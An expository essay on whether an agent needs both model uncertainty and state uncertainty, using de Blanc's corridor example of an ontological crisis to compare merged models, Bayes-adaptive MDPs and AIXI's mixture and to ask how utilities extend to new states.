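# Model uncertainty and state uncertainty: whether an agent needs both, and how its utility function generalises

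## The question and the notions it uses

Model uncertainty and state uncertainty are two ways an agent can fail to know its situation. Suppose an agent believes it is in one of the four cells of a corridor, and its goal is to be in the cell at the right end. It then learns that the corridor may have five cells. Its uncertainty about whether there are four cells or five is model uncertainty, and its uncertainty about which cell it occupies, given the number of cells, is state uncertainty.

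Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, uses the corridor to illustrate a problem about goals. In his version, the agent discovers outright that the corridor has five cells, but its goal was defined for a corridor with four. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean a model, and he calls this problem an ontological crisis because a goal stated in terms of the old model may have no definite meaning in the new one. His larger example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and in a quantum model atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so it is no longer obvious which quantum states satisfy the goal. The corridor raises the same problem in an example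 small enough to write out in full.

Near the end of the paper, de Blanc wondered whether an agent needs both model uncertainty and state uncertainty. Understanding this question requires a few definitions.

### The finite state model

De Blanc works with what he calls a finite state model, which has a finite number of hidden states that the agent never sees directly. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to some state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The probability of a reading depends only on the state the model has just entered. Once the current state is given, the earlier history doesn't help to predict what comes next, so a state is one complete way the world could be at a moment, according to the model.

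Both rules can be written as matrices, which together specify the model completely. With *n* states, each action has an *n* × *n* transition matrix, in which the column for each state lists the probabilities of moving from that state to each of the *n* states. A single observation matrix has a row for each possible reading and a column for each state.

The four-cell corridor has four states, one for each cell. The two actions, left and right, move the agent one cell, except that an agent at an end stays where it is if it tries to go further. The sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. In the matrix for "right", the third column has a 1 in the fourth row and zeros elsewhere, and the fourth column is the same because of the wall. The five-cell corridor has one more state but follows the same rules. Nothing in either corridor is random, though the matrices would allow it.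 If the agent's moves failed one time in ten, a column would hold a 0.9 and a 0.1 where it now holds a single 1.

The two models have the same actions and readings and differ only in their states. De Blanc assumes throughout that actions and readings are shared, because the agent's embodiment fixes both. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), which covers planning when the true model is hidden among several candidates, similarly relies on the candidates sharing actions and observations, so that one policy (a rule from what the agent has observed to what it does) can run in all of them. For example, "go right until the sensor reads *right end*" works in both corridors, while "go to cell 5" makes sense in only one.

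The "POMDP" in that title is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model in planning research for an agent that cannot see its state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) defines a POMDP as having states, actions, observations, the two probability rules, a reward for each action in each state, a starting distribution, a discount factor for later rewards and a time horizon. De Blanc's finite state model has no reward. He keeps the goal outside the model, which lets him replace the model and ask what happens to the goal.

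### Probabilities over states and over models

A belief is a probability distribution over the states of one model: a number for each state, none of them negative, adding up to 1. The agent revises it after every action and reading. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *z* the reading, the new probability of a state *s′* is proportional to

P(*z* | *s′*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

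The sum over all the states the agent might have been in gives the chance that the action led to *s′*. The factor in front scales that chance by how likely the reading is in *s′*.

Suppose the agent is certain that there are four cells, so it has no model uncertainty, and starts with probability 1/4 on each. The sensor reads "neither end", which rules out cells 1 and 4 and leaves probability 1/2 on each of cells 2 and 3. The agent steps right, so it now has probability 1/2 on each of cells 3 and 4. A reading of "right end" then puts all the probability on cell 4, and a reading of "neither end" puts it all on cell 3. Either reading removes the remaining state uncertainty.

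An agent can also have model uncertainty without state uncertainty. Suppose it knows that it starts at the left end and gives probability 1/2 to each corridor. Within either model, it knows which cell it is in. It steps right twice and reads "neither" both times, as both models predict. At the third step, the four-cell model predicts "right end" and the five-cell model predicts "neither". The ordinary rule then raises or lowers each model's probability according to how probable that model made the reading.

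Usually the agent has both kinds of uncertainty, and a single reading can change both. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/2 for each corridor, spread evenly over the cells within it. The reading "neither" has probability 2/4 in the short corridor and 3/5 in the long one, because a larger share of the long corridor's cells are interior. After that reading, the long corridor has probability 6/11, or about 0.55. The reading also rules out the end cells of whichever corridor the agent is in.

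Economists make the same distinction. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, separates "a state uncertainty within models and a model uncertainty across them", and he assigns subjective probabilities to the models. His standard illustration is an urn. The colour of the ball you draw is the state, and each possible composition of the urn gives a model. Unlike the models in the corridor example, Marinacci's models are rival probability distributions over one shared set of states, so drawing red means the same thing in every model, and a bet on red has the same payoff. The candidate models of Bovy and colleagues also share their states. Their examples include experts on an endangered bird species who disagree about the dynamics but describe the situation in the same vocabulary. In de Blanc's case each model has its own states, which causes his problem.

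Authors also differ in what they include in the "state". In Marinacci's example of a central bank choosing an inflation target, the state contains both the random shocks to the economy and the coefficients that determine which model of the economy is true. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) takes a parametric statistical model as its state space. Each "state of nature" is then one set of parameter values, which fixes a whole process for generating data, so it resembles one of de Blanc's models more than one of his states. Some authors thus treat as part of the state what others treat as part of the model, which suggests that the distinction may be partly a matter of labelling.

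### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each state, higher for better. In the four-cell corridor it gives 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the rest. The expected utility of an action is then, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

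EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome).

In the corridor the outcome is the cell where the agent ends up. With probability 1/2 on cell 2 and 1/2 on cell 3, a step right has expected utility 0.5 and a step left has 0. An expected utility maximiser steps right. (This looks one step ahead. A planner would add up or discount utilities over many steps, which changes nothing about where the numbers come from.)

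Utilities represent more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities 5, 0 and 10 are replaced with 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. One can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, without changing which option is better.

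With two corridors in play the sum has two layers. The agent works out the expected utility of an action within each model and then averages the results by the probabilities of the models:

EU(*a*) = Σₘ P(*m*) × Σₛ P(*s* | *m*, *a*) × U(*s*).

This expression is defined only if U is defined at every state that is possible under any model the agent gives positive probability. U takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the cells of the four-cell corridor, but it is undefined on the five cells of the long corridor.

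De Blanc considers it most plausible that the right end of the old corridor corresponds to the right end of the new one. He allows a second answer, "stretching plausibility a bit", in which the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. That cell is the fourth from the left, as the old goal was. Anything else seems counterintuitive to him. But an intuition about which cell is best is not enough to define a utility function, because the new utilities must be on the same scale as the old ones, as the umbrella example shows. Multiplying only the long corridor's utilities by ten leaves the ranking of cells within each corridor unchanged, but the long corridor then dominates any decision that trades one possibility against the other. Bovy and colleagues face a version of this problem when each candidate model comes with its own reward function.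 They warn that an expert who uses large rewards can bias the resulting policy towards that expert's model, so the experts must first agree on a scale. De Blanc's agent has the further problem that it starts with a utility function for the old model only.

### What de Blanc proposed and left open

The paper mainly develops a way to keep the models separate and transfer utilities between them, using a computed map from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many models. A programmer would assign utilities by hand in one model simple enough to understand, and an automatic procedure would translate them to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The paper simplifies this to two models, one old and one new.

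In the closing section, he turned to "difficult philosophical problems". The first concerns the set-up itself. He noted that he had treated uncertainty about which model is correct separately from uncertainty about the world's state given a model. "We may wish to eliminate this distinction," he wrote. A designer could write down one model "but only give utilities for some states of the model", and hope that the agent could "generalize" from those states to the rest.

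The proposal is three sentences long. De Blanc gives no rule for generalising the utility function, does not try the idea on the corridor, and does not say whether he expects it to be easier than translation. He leaves it as an open problem and hopes that others will take it up. Some early readers doubted that it was time even for the paper's main method. In a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter agreed that the problem was important. But the commenter thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

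### Prediction, choice and the utilities themselves

"Eliminate the distinction" could mean several things, and two example agents help to distinguish them. The first is uncertain only about the state. It is certain that the corridor has four cells, and it assigns probability 1/2 each to being in cell 2 and cell 3. The second is uncertain only about the model. It is certain that it is in the third cell from the left, and it assigns probability 1/2 to each corridor.

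If both agents step right, each expects the reading "right end" with probability 1/2, and their forecasts continue to agree as long as they keep going right. If they step left, the first agent gives probability 1/2 to finding itself at the left end, and the second gives 0. The question is whether this difference depends on the distinction between models and states, or whether a single list of possibilities with a probability on each would reproduce both agents' forecasts.

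Once the utilities are given, the expected-utility formula does not distinguish model uncertainty from state uncertainty. If all nine cells are filled in, with 1 for the right end of either corridor and 0 elsewhere, a step right has expected utility 0.5 for both agents. A separate question is whether a rational agent may still care about the source of its uncertainty, and be warier when it does not know which model is correct. Marinacci sets out a criterion that ignores the distinction and then modifies it, citing experimental and empirical evidence that the distinction affects how people value their options.

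Whether the distinction matters for utilities is a separate question. The first agent only needs utilities for the four cells it started with. The second needs more, because if the corridor is long, a step right puts it in the fourth cell of five. The step has an expected utility of 0.5 if that cell is scored 0, or 1 if it is scored 1, as on de Blanc's less favoured reading. Neither the agent's probabilities nor its original goal determines which score is right. Listing both corridors as the nine states of one merged model might settle the question about prediction, and perhaps the one about choice, but five of the nine states would still have no utility assigned.

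## What separates a model from a state

In the corridor, the number of cells seems clearly to belong to the model, and the agent's cell to the state. But De Blanc gives no general rule for sorting other facts, and it is hard to judge whether an agent needs the distinction without first defining it. Engineers, statisticians, economists and philosophers have all made a distinction of this kind, but they define it differently.

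### Fixed models and changing states

The simplest proposal is that a model stays fixed while the state changes. For example, when the agent takes a step, it changes which cell it occupies but not the number of cells. De Blanc's finite state model fits this proposal exactly because its matrices are the same at every time step.

Now suppose the agent's motor wears out, so that each attempted step fails with a probability that starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.001 with every attempt. Over ten steps the probability only rises to about 0.11, so a designer could write 0.1 into the transition matrices and treat it as part of the model. Over 400 steps it reaches 0.5, so the designer has to track the failure rate as it changes and include it in the state, like the agent's cell. Whether the failure rate belongs in the model or the state depends here on the length of the plan.

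Control engineers developed adaptive control for systems whose laws change slowly, and later used it mostly for systems whose laws are constant but unknown. Åström (1987) showed in *Adaptive Feedback Control* that the rules for such controllers can be derived from stochastic control theory, the general theory of controlling systems subject to chance, so an unknown law did not need a separate theory.

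One could defend the proposal by treating the law of wear (add 0.001 per attempt), which is constant, as the model and the current failure rate as part of the state. This works until the rate of wear changes too, perhaps because the corridor gets colder. Also, some facts never change but don't look like part of a model. If the agent doesn't know whether a pipe runs under cell 2, and nothing can move the pipe, most designers would still treat its presence as part of the corridor's state.

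### Laws and conditions

The pipe causes no trouble if a model consists of laws and a state is a condition the world can be in under those laws. De Blanc's agent taught classical physics fits this proposal, because the positions of the atoms are part of the state and the mechanics that governs them, classical or quantum, is part of the model.

De Blanc's corridor does not fit well with the proposal that models describe laws and states describe passing conditions. Builders could add a fifth cell without changing the laws of physics, yet de Blanc counts the corridor's length as part of the model because the transition matrices depend on it. If that makes the length a law, then "law" just means whatever the designer wrote into the matrices, and the proposal is circular. In an example from Marinacci, a passing condition, the weather, determines the model. A bettor thinks that the local football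 team wins with probability 1/5 in rain, 1/2 under cloud and 7/10 in sunshine. The states are "win" and "lose", and the bettor has three models, one for each kind of weather.

Others have included laws in the states. According to Bradley and Drechsler's *Types of Uncertainty* (2013), the philosopher David Lewis treated states as "dependency hypotheses", complete propositions about how consequences depend causally on what the agent does. "A step right would lead to the right end, and a step left would lead to cell 2" is part of a state in Lewis's sense. In de Blanc's terms, it combines a fact about where the agent is with a fact about the transition matrices.

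### What unlimited data would remove

Another way to separate the two is to imagine that the agent could collect data for ever. Model uncertainty is what the data would remove, and state uncertainty is what would remain. Engineers make a similar distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, count an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and as aleatory otherwise. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias. After a million tosses you would know the bias very well, but you still couldn't predict the next toss.

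A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains where the unknown bias comes from. Suppose you have a probability for every finite sequence of heads and tails, and it depends only on how many of each the sequence contains. You then think HHT exactly as probable as THH. Statisticians call such beliefs exchangeable. Suppose also that there is no limit to how long the sequence might be. The theorem states that there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails,

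P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ).

The expression θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. So if your beliefs are exchangeable, you make the same forecasts as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and spreads probability over the possible chances according to μ. This holds even if you started with no opinion about chances.

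Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit* that starts with the first few tosses of a very long run. Given the share of heads in the whole run, exchangeability makes every arrangement of those heads equally probable, so the first few tosses behave like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. If the urn is huge, taking out a ball hardly changes the mixture, so the draws are almost independent. As the run grows without limit, your distribution over the share of heads converges to μ.

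De Finetti concluded that objective chances do not exist. Schwarz defends a milder view, on which people can have beliefs about chances, some of which they can call true, without assuming that chance is an additional part of the physical world. On either view, the theorem weakens the idea that model uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty, because you can describe the same person as unsure which model of the coin is correct, or as having one distribution over sequences of tosses and no models.

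The theorem depends on exchangeability, which often fails. After HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT, most people would expect heads next, but they wouldn't after a jumbled sequence with eight of each. The corridor's readings aren't exchangeable either, since an agent that keeps walking right can read "neither" and then "right end" but never the reverse. Versions of the theorem exist for weaker symmetries, but Schwarz doubts that ideal rationality requires even those. He suggests that limited agents have symmetrical beliefs because they lack the resources for anything else. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible outcomes, far too many to store and update one at a time, whereas a suitable distribution over an unknown chance can be stored as two numbers. If he is right, an agent might separate models from states mainly to save memory.

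Even where the unlimited-data test gives an answer, that answer differs from de Blanc's. An agent that knows there are four cells can find out which one it is in by walking right for at most three steps, so data removes its state uncertainty completely. But some model uncertainty never goes away. If a locked door hides the fifth cell, so that the fourth reads "right end", a five-cell corridor produces the same readings as a four-cell one for ever. The answers differ because Marinacci uses "state uncertainty" for the randomness of an outcome, such as the colour of the next ball, while de Blanc also uses it for ignorance of a present fact, such as which cell the agent is in. One kind can turn into the other without anyone learning anything. In an example from the National Academies Press's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, the uncertainty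 about a coin is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed out of sight, although the amount of uncertainty is the same.

It is also unclear what the data may be used for. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR Blogposts review of definitions in machine learning, considers a learner that can fit only straight lines to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data it gets. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a richer class of models could.

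### Uncertainty within models and across them

The version in economics asks only how the decision-maker has set up the problem. Marinacci's decision-maker starts with a set of rival models and a probability for each. Averaging over the models gives what he calls the predictive probability of an event *E*:

P(*E*) = Σₘ P(*m*) × P(*E* | *m*).

In one example, a 70-year-old smoker named John looks up his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and five medical websites give him 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. John faces model uncertainty about which percentage to believe and, whichever he believes, state uncertainty about whether he will have a heart attack. If he trusts the sites equally, his predictive probability is their average, 36%.

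That average hides a lot, as two coins show. The first coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and you think these equally likely. The second coin is fair, and you know it. On one toss, each coin gives heads with probability 0.5. For two heads in a row, the first coin gives

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

and the fair coin gives 0.5² = 0.25. The difference comes from learning. One head raises the probability that the first coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second toss lands heads with probability 0.82. With the fair coin it stays at 0.5. A single toss can't reveal the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, which shows up only in repeated observations.

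If a single coin is equally likely to have bias 0.9 or 0.1, the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.41. If each toss instead uses a new coin from a large bag, half of them with bias 0.9 and half with bias 0.1, the probability falls to 0.25, even though you start with the same uncertainty about each coin's bias. The figure of 0.41 therefore shows that something unknown persists from one toss to the next, but not whether it is a model or an unchanging part of the state.

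The distinction is even less clear in Marinacci's own mathematics. When a decision concerns a series of tosses, he takes a state to be the entire infinite sequence. A coin with bias 0.9 produces, with probability 1, a sequence in which the share of heads tends to 0.9. Anyone who knew the state could therefore tell whether the bias was 0.9 or 0.1, and so would know the model. Whether the bias counts as part of the model or part of the state thus depends on whether "state" means one toss or all of them.

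Another problem is that the same uncertainty can be described as lying between models or within one. Suppose an official deciding whether to evacuate consults several seismologists, each certain how hard the ground will shake, who all give different figures. There is no uncertainty within any of their models, so all of it is model uncertainty. If a single seismologist instead gave each figure the same probability as the official gives to the expert behind it, all the uncertainty would be within one model. The official would face the same possibilities with the same probabilities either way. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that is unsure whether it is in cell 2 or cell 3 can be redescribed as unsure between two models, one that places it in cell 2 and one that places it in cell 3. Marinacci calls the distinction "questionable at an ontological level" in decision problems, because all the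 relevant uncertainty reflects what the decision-maker knows, but he keeps it because he finds it useful in applications.

### When none of the models is correct

Marinacci assumes that the true model is in the decision-maker's set of models. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues drop this assumption in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*. They divide uncertainty into risk (which state, given a model), model ambiguity (which model in the set) and misspecification (whether the correct model is in the set at all). Using bets on decks of cards, they found that people treat these three layers differently. One deck is half black and half red. Another is either 25% or 75% black, with unknown odds of each. A third has at least an even chance of being 25% or 75% black, but may have some other share of black cards.

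An agent that updates correctly can still reach wrong conclusions if its set of models doesn't include the true one. Suppose it considers only the biases 0.9 and 0.1, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. If the agent starts with even odds and sees two more heads than tails, it puts the odds at 81 to 1 for a bias of 0.9. If it sees two more tails than heads, it is equally confident of 0.1. With a fair coin, heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the agent swings between these two wrong conclusions for ever, however much data it gets. The failure is easier to notice in the corridor. If there are really six cells, an agent that starts at the left end and takes four steps right will read "neither", which has probability 0 in both the four-cell and the five-cell model, so the updating rule requires dividing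 by zero.

This third layer is hard to separate from model uncertainty. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, point out that someone who knew precisely how a model was wrong would presumably fix it. If the agent only suspects a particular error, it can add the corrected model to its set and choose among models as before. If it allows for every possible error, it may be able to say little of value about the decision. What counts as misspecification therefore depends on which models the designer listed, and models that nobody has conceived are even harder to deal with.

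### Nature, object and severity

Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty by its nature, object and severity, rather than splitting it in two. Its nature is modal if it is about what could be the case, empirical if it is about what is the case, and normative if it is about what would be desirable. Its object is either the actual world or a way things could have been. If nobody is going to break into your house, your doubt about whether the alarm would sound is counterfactual. Its severity runs from certainty, through mild uncertainty (you know enough for a precise judgement) and severe uncertainty (you know enough only for an imprecise one), to ignorance.

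State uncertainty here means empirical uncertainty about the actual world. In an example from Leonard Savage, who founded the standard theory of subjective expected utility, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten.

Model uncertainty is not a separate category in this scheme. If the agent has listed four cells and five cells as the possible lengths of the corridor, its doubt about the length is state uncertainty, like the cook's. If it suspects that the list is missing possibilities, that uncertainty is modal and is called "state-space uncertainty". Uncertainty about what would happen if it stepped right is counterfactual and is called "option uncertainty". If the agent doesn't know what the cells of the long corridor are worth, it has "ethical uncertainty", which covers anything that matters to the agent, whether or not morality is involved.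 The possibility of a fifth cell can raise all four kinds of uncertainty at once.

Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that converting one kind of uncertainty into another makes it more severe. Suppose you don't know whether an umbrella would keep you dry, because it may have holes or the wind may turn it inside out. You can convert this into state uncertainty by defining each state as a full list of what every act would lead to. But then you need probabilities for those lists, which you probably don't have. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of the carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

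The argument for this thesis goes case by case and includes no measure of severity, so the thesis isn't a general law. It also doesn't apply to every relabelling. An agent that already has a precise probability for each corridor, and for each cell within it, loses nothing by calling the length part of the state, because it can multiply those probabilities. The thesis is more worrying when the agent has no numbers to start from, and de Blanc's agent has none for the value of the five new cells.

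### Whether there is one correct split

The earthquake panel considered nearly this question in its own field and concluded that the split between epistemic uncertainty and randomness depends on the model. An analyst can model earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random at a constant rate, or as coming from an uncertain number of faults, each with an unknown position, orientation and state of stress. Because so little is known about the faults, the two models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard estimate, but the epistemic part is much larger in the model with faults. The National Academies Press review concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic.

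According to ICLR Blogposts, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen go further and treat the label as the modeller's own choice, which shows others what the modeller is trying to reduce. The review applies their reasoning to a chatbot that receives an unclear question. The chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible if it has to answer now, but reducible if it may ask a follow-up question.

This seems right about the labels, and none of the proposals above picks out a single correct split. But any adequate description of the coin with the unknown bias has to give two heads a probability of 0.41, so the modeller must record that the bias persists, whether under "model" or "state".

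These proposals all omit the fact that only the short corridor's cells have utilities. This difference would separate the two corridors even if the agent could never tell them apart by observation.

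## Treating the choice of model as part of the state

The most direct way to drop the distinction is to count the model as part of the state. The length of the corridor then becomes a hidden fact about the agent's situation, like the cell it occupies. Researchers have done this for decades in planning and learning, where it works well.

### Building the merged model

Each state of the merged model is a pair: a model, and a state of that model. The short corridor supplies four pairs and the long corridor five, so the merged model has nine states, which we can name short 1 to short 4 and long 1 to long 5. (The designer has to list both corridors in advance.)

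For each action, the designer places the old transition matrices in blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix and fills the rest with zeros. The new 9 × 9 matrix for "right" looks like this:

| | from a short-corridor cell | from a long-corridor cell |
|---|---|---|
| to a short-corridor cell | old 4 × 4 matrix | zeros |
| to a long-corridor cell | zeros | old 5 × 5 matrix |

The two blocks of zeros stop the agent from crossing between corridors. The 3 × 4 and 3 × 5 observation matrices go side by side to make one 3 × 9 matrix, which is possible because both corridors have the same three readings.

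The starting probability of a pair is the prior probability of the model times the prior probability of the state within it:

P(*m*, *s*) = P(*m*) × P(*s* | *m*).

If the agent gives each corridor probability 1/2 and spreads it evenly over that corridor's cells, each cell in the short corridor gets 1/8 and each cell in the long one gets 1/10. Every column of the new matrices still adds up to 1, so the result is a finite state model in de Blanc's sense.

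Bovy and colleagues use almost the same construction for their disagreeing experts. They pair each state with the number of an environment, and that number stays the same in every transition. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) go further and define a set of rival models as one model with several possible starting states, so not knowing the model means not knowing where the agent starts.

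The merged form can also describe a change from one model to another, which separate models can't because they have no entries for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance at every step that builders add a fifth cell to the short corridor, turning it into the long one. The designer can represent this by moving 0.01 of the probability in each short-corridor column into the block of zeros below it.

### The corridor as nine states

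Suppose the agent's first reading is "neither end". Applying the usual updating rule to all nine states gives these probabilities.

| State | Before | Chance of "neither" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| short 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| short 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.227 |
| short 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.227 |
| short 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| long 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| long 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.182 |
| long 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.182 |
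| long 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.182 |
| long 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the reading, the five surviving states had a total probability of 0.55, of which 0.3 belonged to states in the long corridor. The probability of the long corridor is therefore 0.3/0.55 = 6/11 after the reading, as in the two-layer calculation. The agent has updated its beliefs about both its corridor and its cell in one operation.

If the agent steps right and reads "neither" again, three states remain possible: short 3 with probability 5/13, and long 3 and long 4 with probability 4/13 each. The probability that the corridor is long is now 8/13, about 0.62. If the agent steps right once more and reads "right end", it is in short 4 with probability 5/9 or long 5 with probability 4/9. It knows that it is at the right end but not how long the corridor is. It could find out by walking three cells to the left, where it would read "left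 end" in the short corridor and "neither" in the long one. Whether the walk is worthwhile depends on the value of the long corridor's cells.

### Why the two descriptions agree

The agreement holds for any finite list of models with the same actions and readings. Take any sequence of actions *a*₁ … *a*ₙ and readings *z*₁ … *z*ₙ. In the merged model, the probability of the readings is a sum over all the paths through the states that could have produced them. A path that switches models includes a transition of probability 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. The remaining paths fall into one group for each model, and every path in a group has the factor P(*m*). Hence

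P(*z*₁ … *z*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ) = Σₘ P(*m*) × Pₘ(*z*₁ … *z*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ).

The right-hand side is the forecast of an agent that keeps its models separate and averages their predictions. Since the two agents assign the same probability to every sequence of readings, they also make the same forecast after any history.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of this that doesn't mention states. It defines an environment as any rule that gives probabilities for what the agent will perceive, depending on its actions. It shows that a weighted mixture of environments is itself an environment, and that the mixture's next forecast is the average of the separate forecasts, weighted by the current probability of each environment. If the true environment is in the mixture with prior weight *w*, the expected squared errors in the mixture's forecasts add up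 to at most −ln *w*, however long the agent runs. For a corridor with prior probability 1/2, that limit is about 0.69.

The argument about utility is just as short. The same policy can run in the merged model and in each separate one, since they share actions and readings. If every pair has a utility, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σₘ P(*m*) × EUₘ(π),

where EUₘ(π) is its expected utility if model *m* is correct. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, states this as a theorem about rewards and calls it obvious from the definition. Since every policy has the same expected utility in both descriptions, the best policy is the same too.

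The second half of the theorem is that the best policy for the mixture does at most as well, on average, as an agent that is told the correct model first. An example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows how large the gap can be. There are two possible environments, and the agent's first action sends it to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or "hell", where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. Over ten steps, an agent that knows its environment collects a total reward of 10. If the agent doesn't know its environment and the two are equally likely, no policy has an expected total above 5. An agent that kept two separate models would lose just as much, because the loss comes from not knowing the environment.

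### Unknown transition probabilities

The corridor example has only two models. An agent often has infinitely many, because it doesn't know the exact value of some probability. Suppose the agent can see its cell, and each attempted step succeeds with an unknown probability θ. Every value of θ from 0 to 1 gives a different transition matrix.

One can treat θ as a hidden part of the state. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) does this for whole transition functions, so each state of the enlarged problem contains both the system's condition and the rules by which it changes. The agent never sees the rules, but each move gives it evidence about them.

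A second version replaces the unknown θ with the agent's belief about it, which the agent knows. This gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces to work by Duff in 2002. Its states, called hyper-states, combine the physical state with the numbers that describe the belief. If all values of θ are equally likely at first, two numbers are enough: α, which is one more than the number of steps that have worked, and β, which is one more than the number that have failed. The probability that the next step works is α/(α + β).

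Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 with α = β = 1. If it tries to go right, it reaches either the hyper-state (cell 3, α = 2, β = 1) or the hyper-state (cell 2, α = 1, β = 2), each with probability 1/2. If it reaches cell 3, its next step succeeds with probability 2/3. Although θ is unknown, the transition probabilities between hyper-states are known, so the agent can plan as if it had a single known model. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe this as turning uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state of a larger state space.

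The plan takes account of what the agent will learn. An action that brings no immediate reward may still be worth taking, because it leads to a hyper-state with a better-informed belief. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem therefore balances exploring against using what the agent already knows, without a separate rule for exploration.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) applies this approach to GRPO, a method of training language models in which the model attempts each question several times. The planner decides which questions get more attempts while the model's chance of success on each is unknown. Its state consists only of the α and β for every question, which represent beliefs about these unknown probabilities. The original physical state is left out because α and β already contain all the information in it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement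 Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses hyper-states for goals written as logical formulas about what happens over time, such as reaching one place while always avoiding another. The agent maximises its probability of satisfying the formula.

### AIXI's mixture

Hutter's AIXI extends the same idea to every computable environment. AIXI is a theoretical agent that receives an observation and a reward at each step and tries to maximise its total reward. In one version of the definition, an environment is a program that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI combines these environments into one mixture and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward in that mixture.

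Each of these programs is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. Hutter points out that a probability distribution over such programs has two interpretations. The environment may really be random, or it may be deterministic and the agent may not know which program is running. The two can also be combined.

In the corridor example, this gives nine programs, one for each combination of corridor and starting cell. The first "neither" eliminates four, and the calculation is the same as in the table above. As with the disagreeing seismologists, we can call the nine programs either nine states of one model or nine separate models, and the forecasts are identical.

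However, AIXI's mixture isn't quite an ordinary environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that its probabilities don't form a proper measure, so AIXI is not simply a special case of an agent that knows its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that some programs eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all beforehand. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

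One can interpret the missing probability as a chance that the agent's history ends, or as ignorance about what comes next. The choice matters once the agent has a utility function over histories, because the first interpretation requires a utility for histories that end. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns 1 at every step, while action 2 earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, and an ended history earns nothing more, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3. A different utility for ending could reverse the ranking, and the mixture's predictions don't determine what that utility should be.

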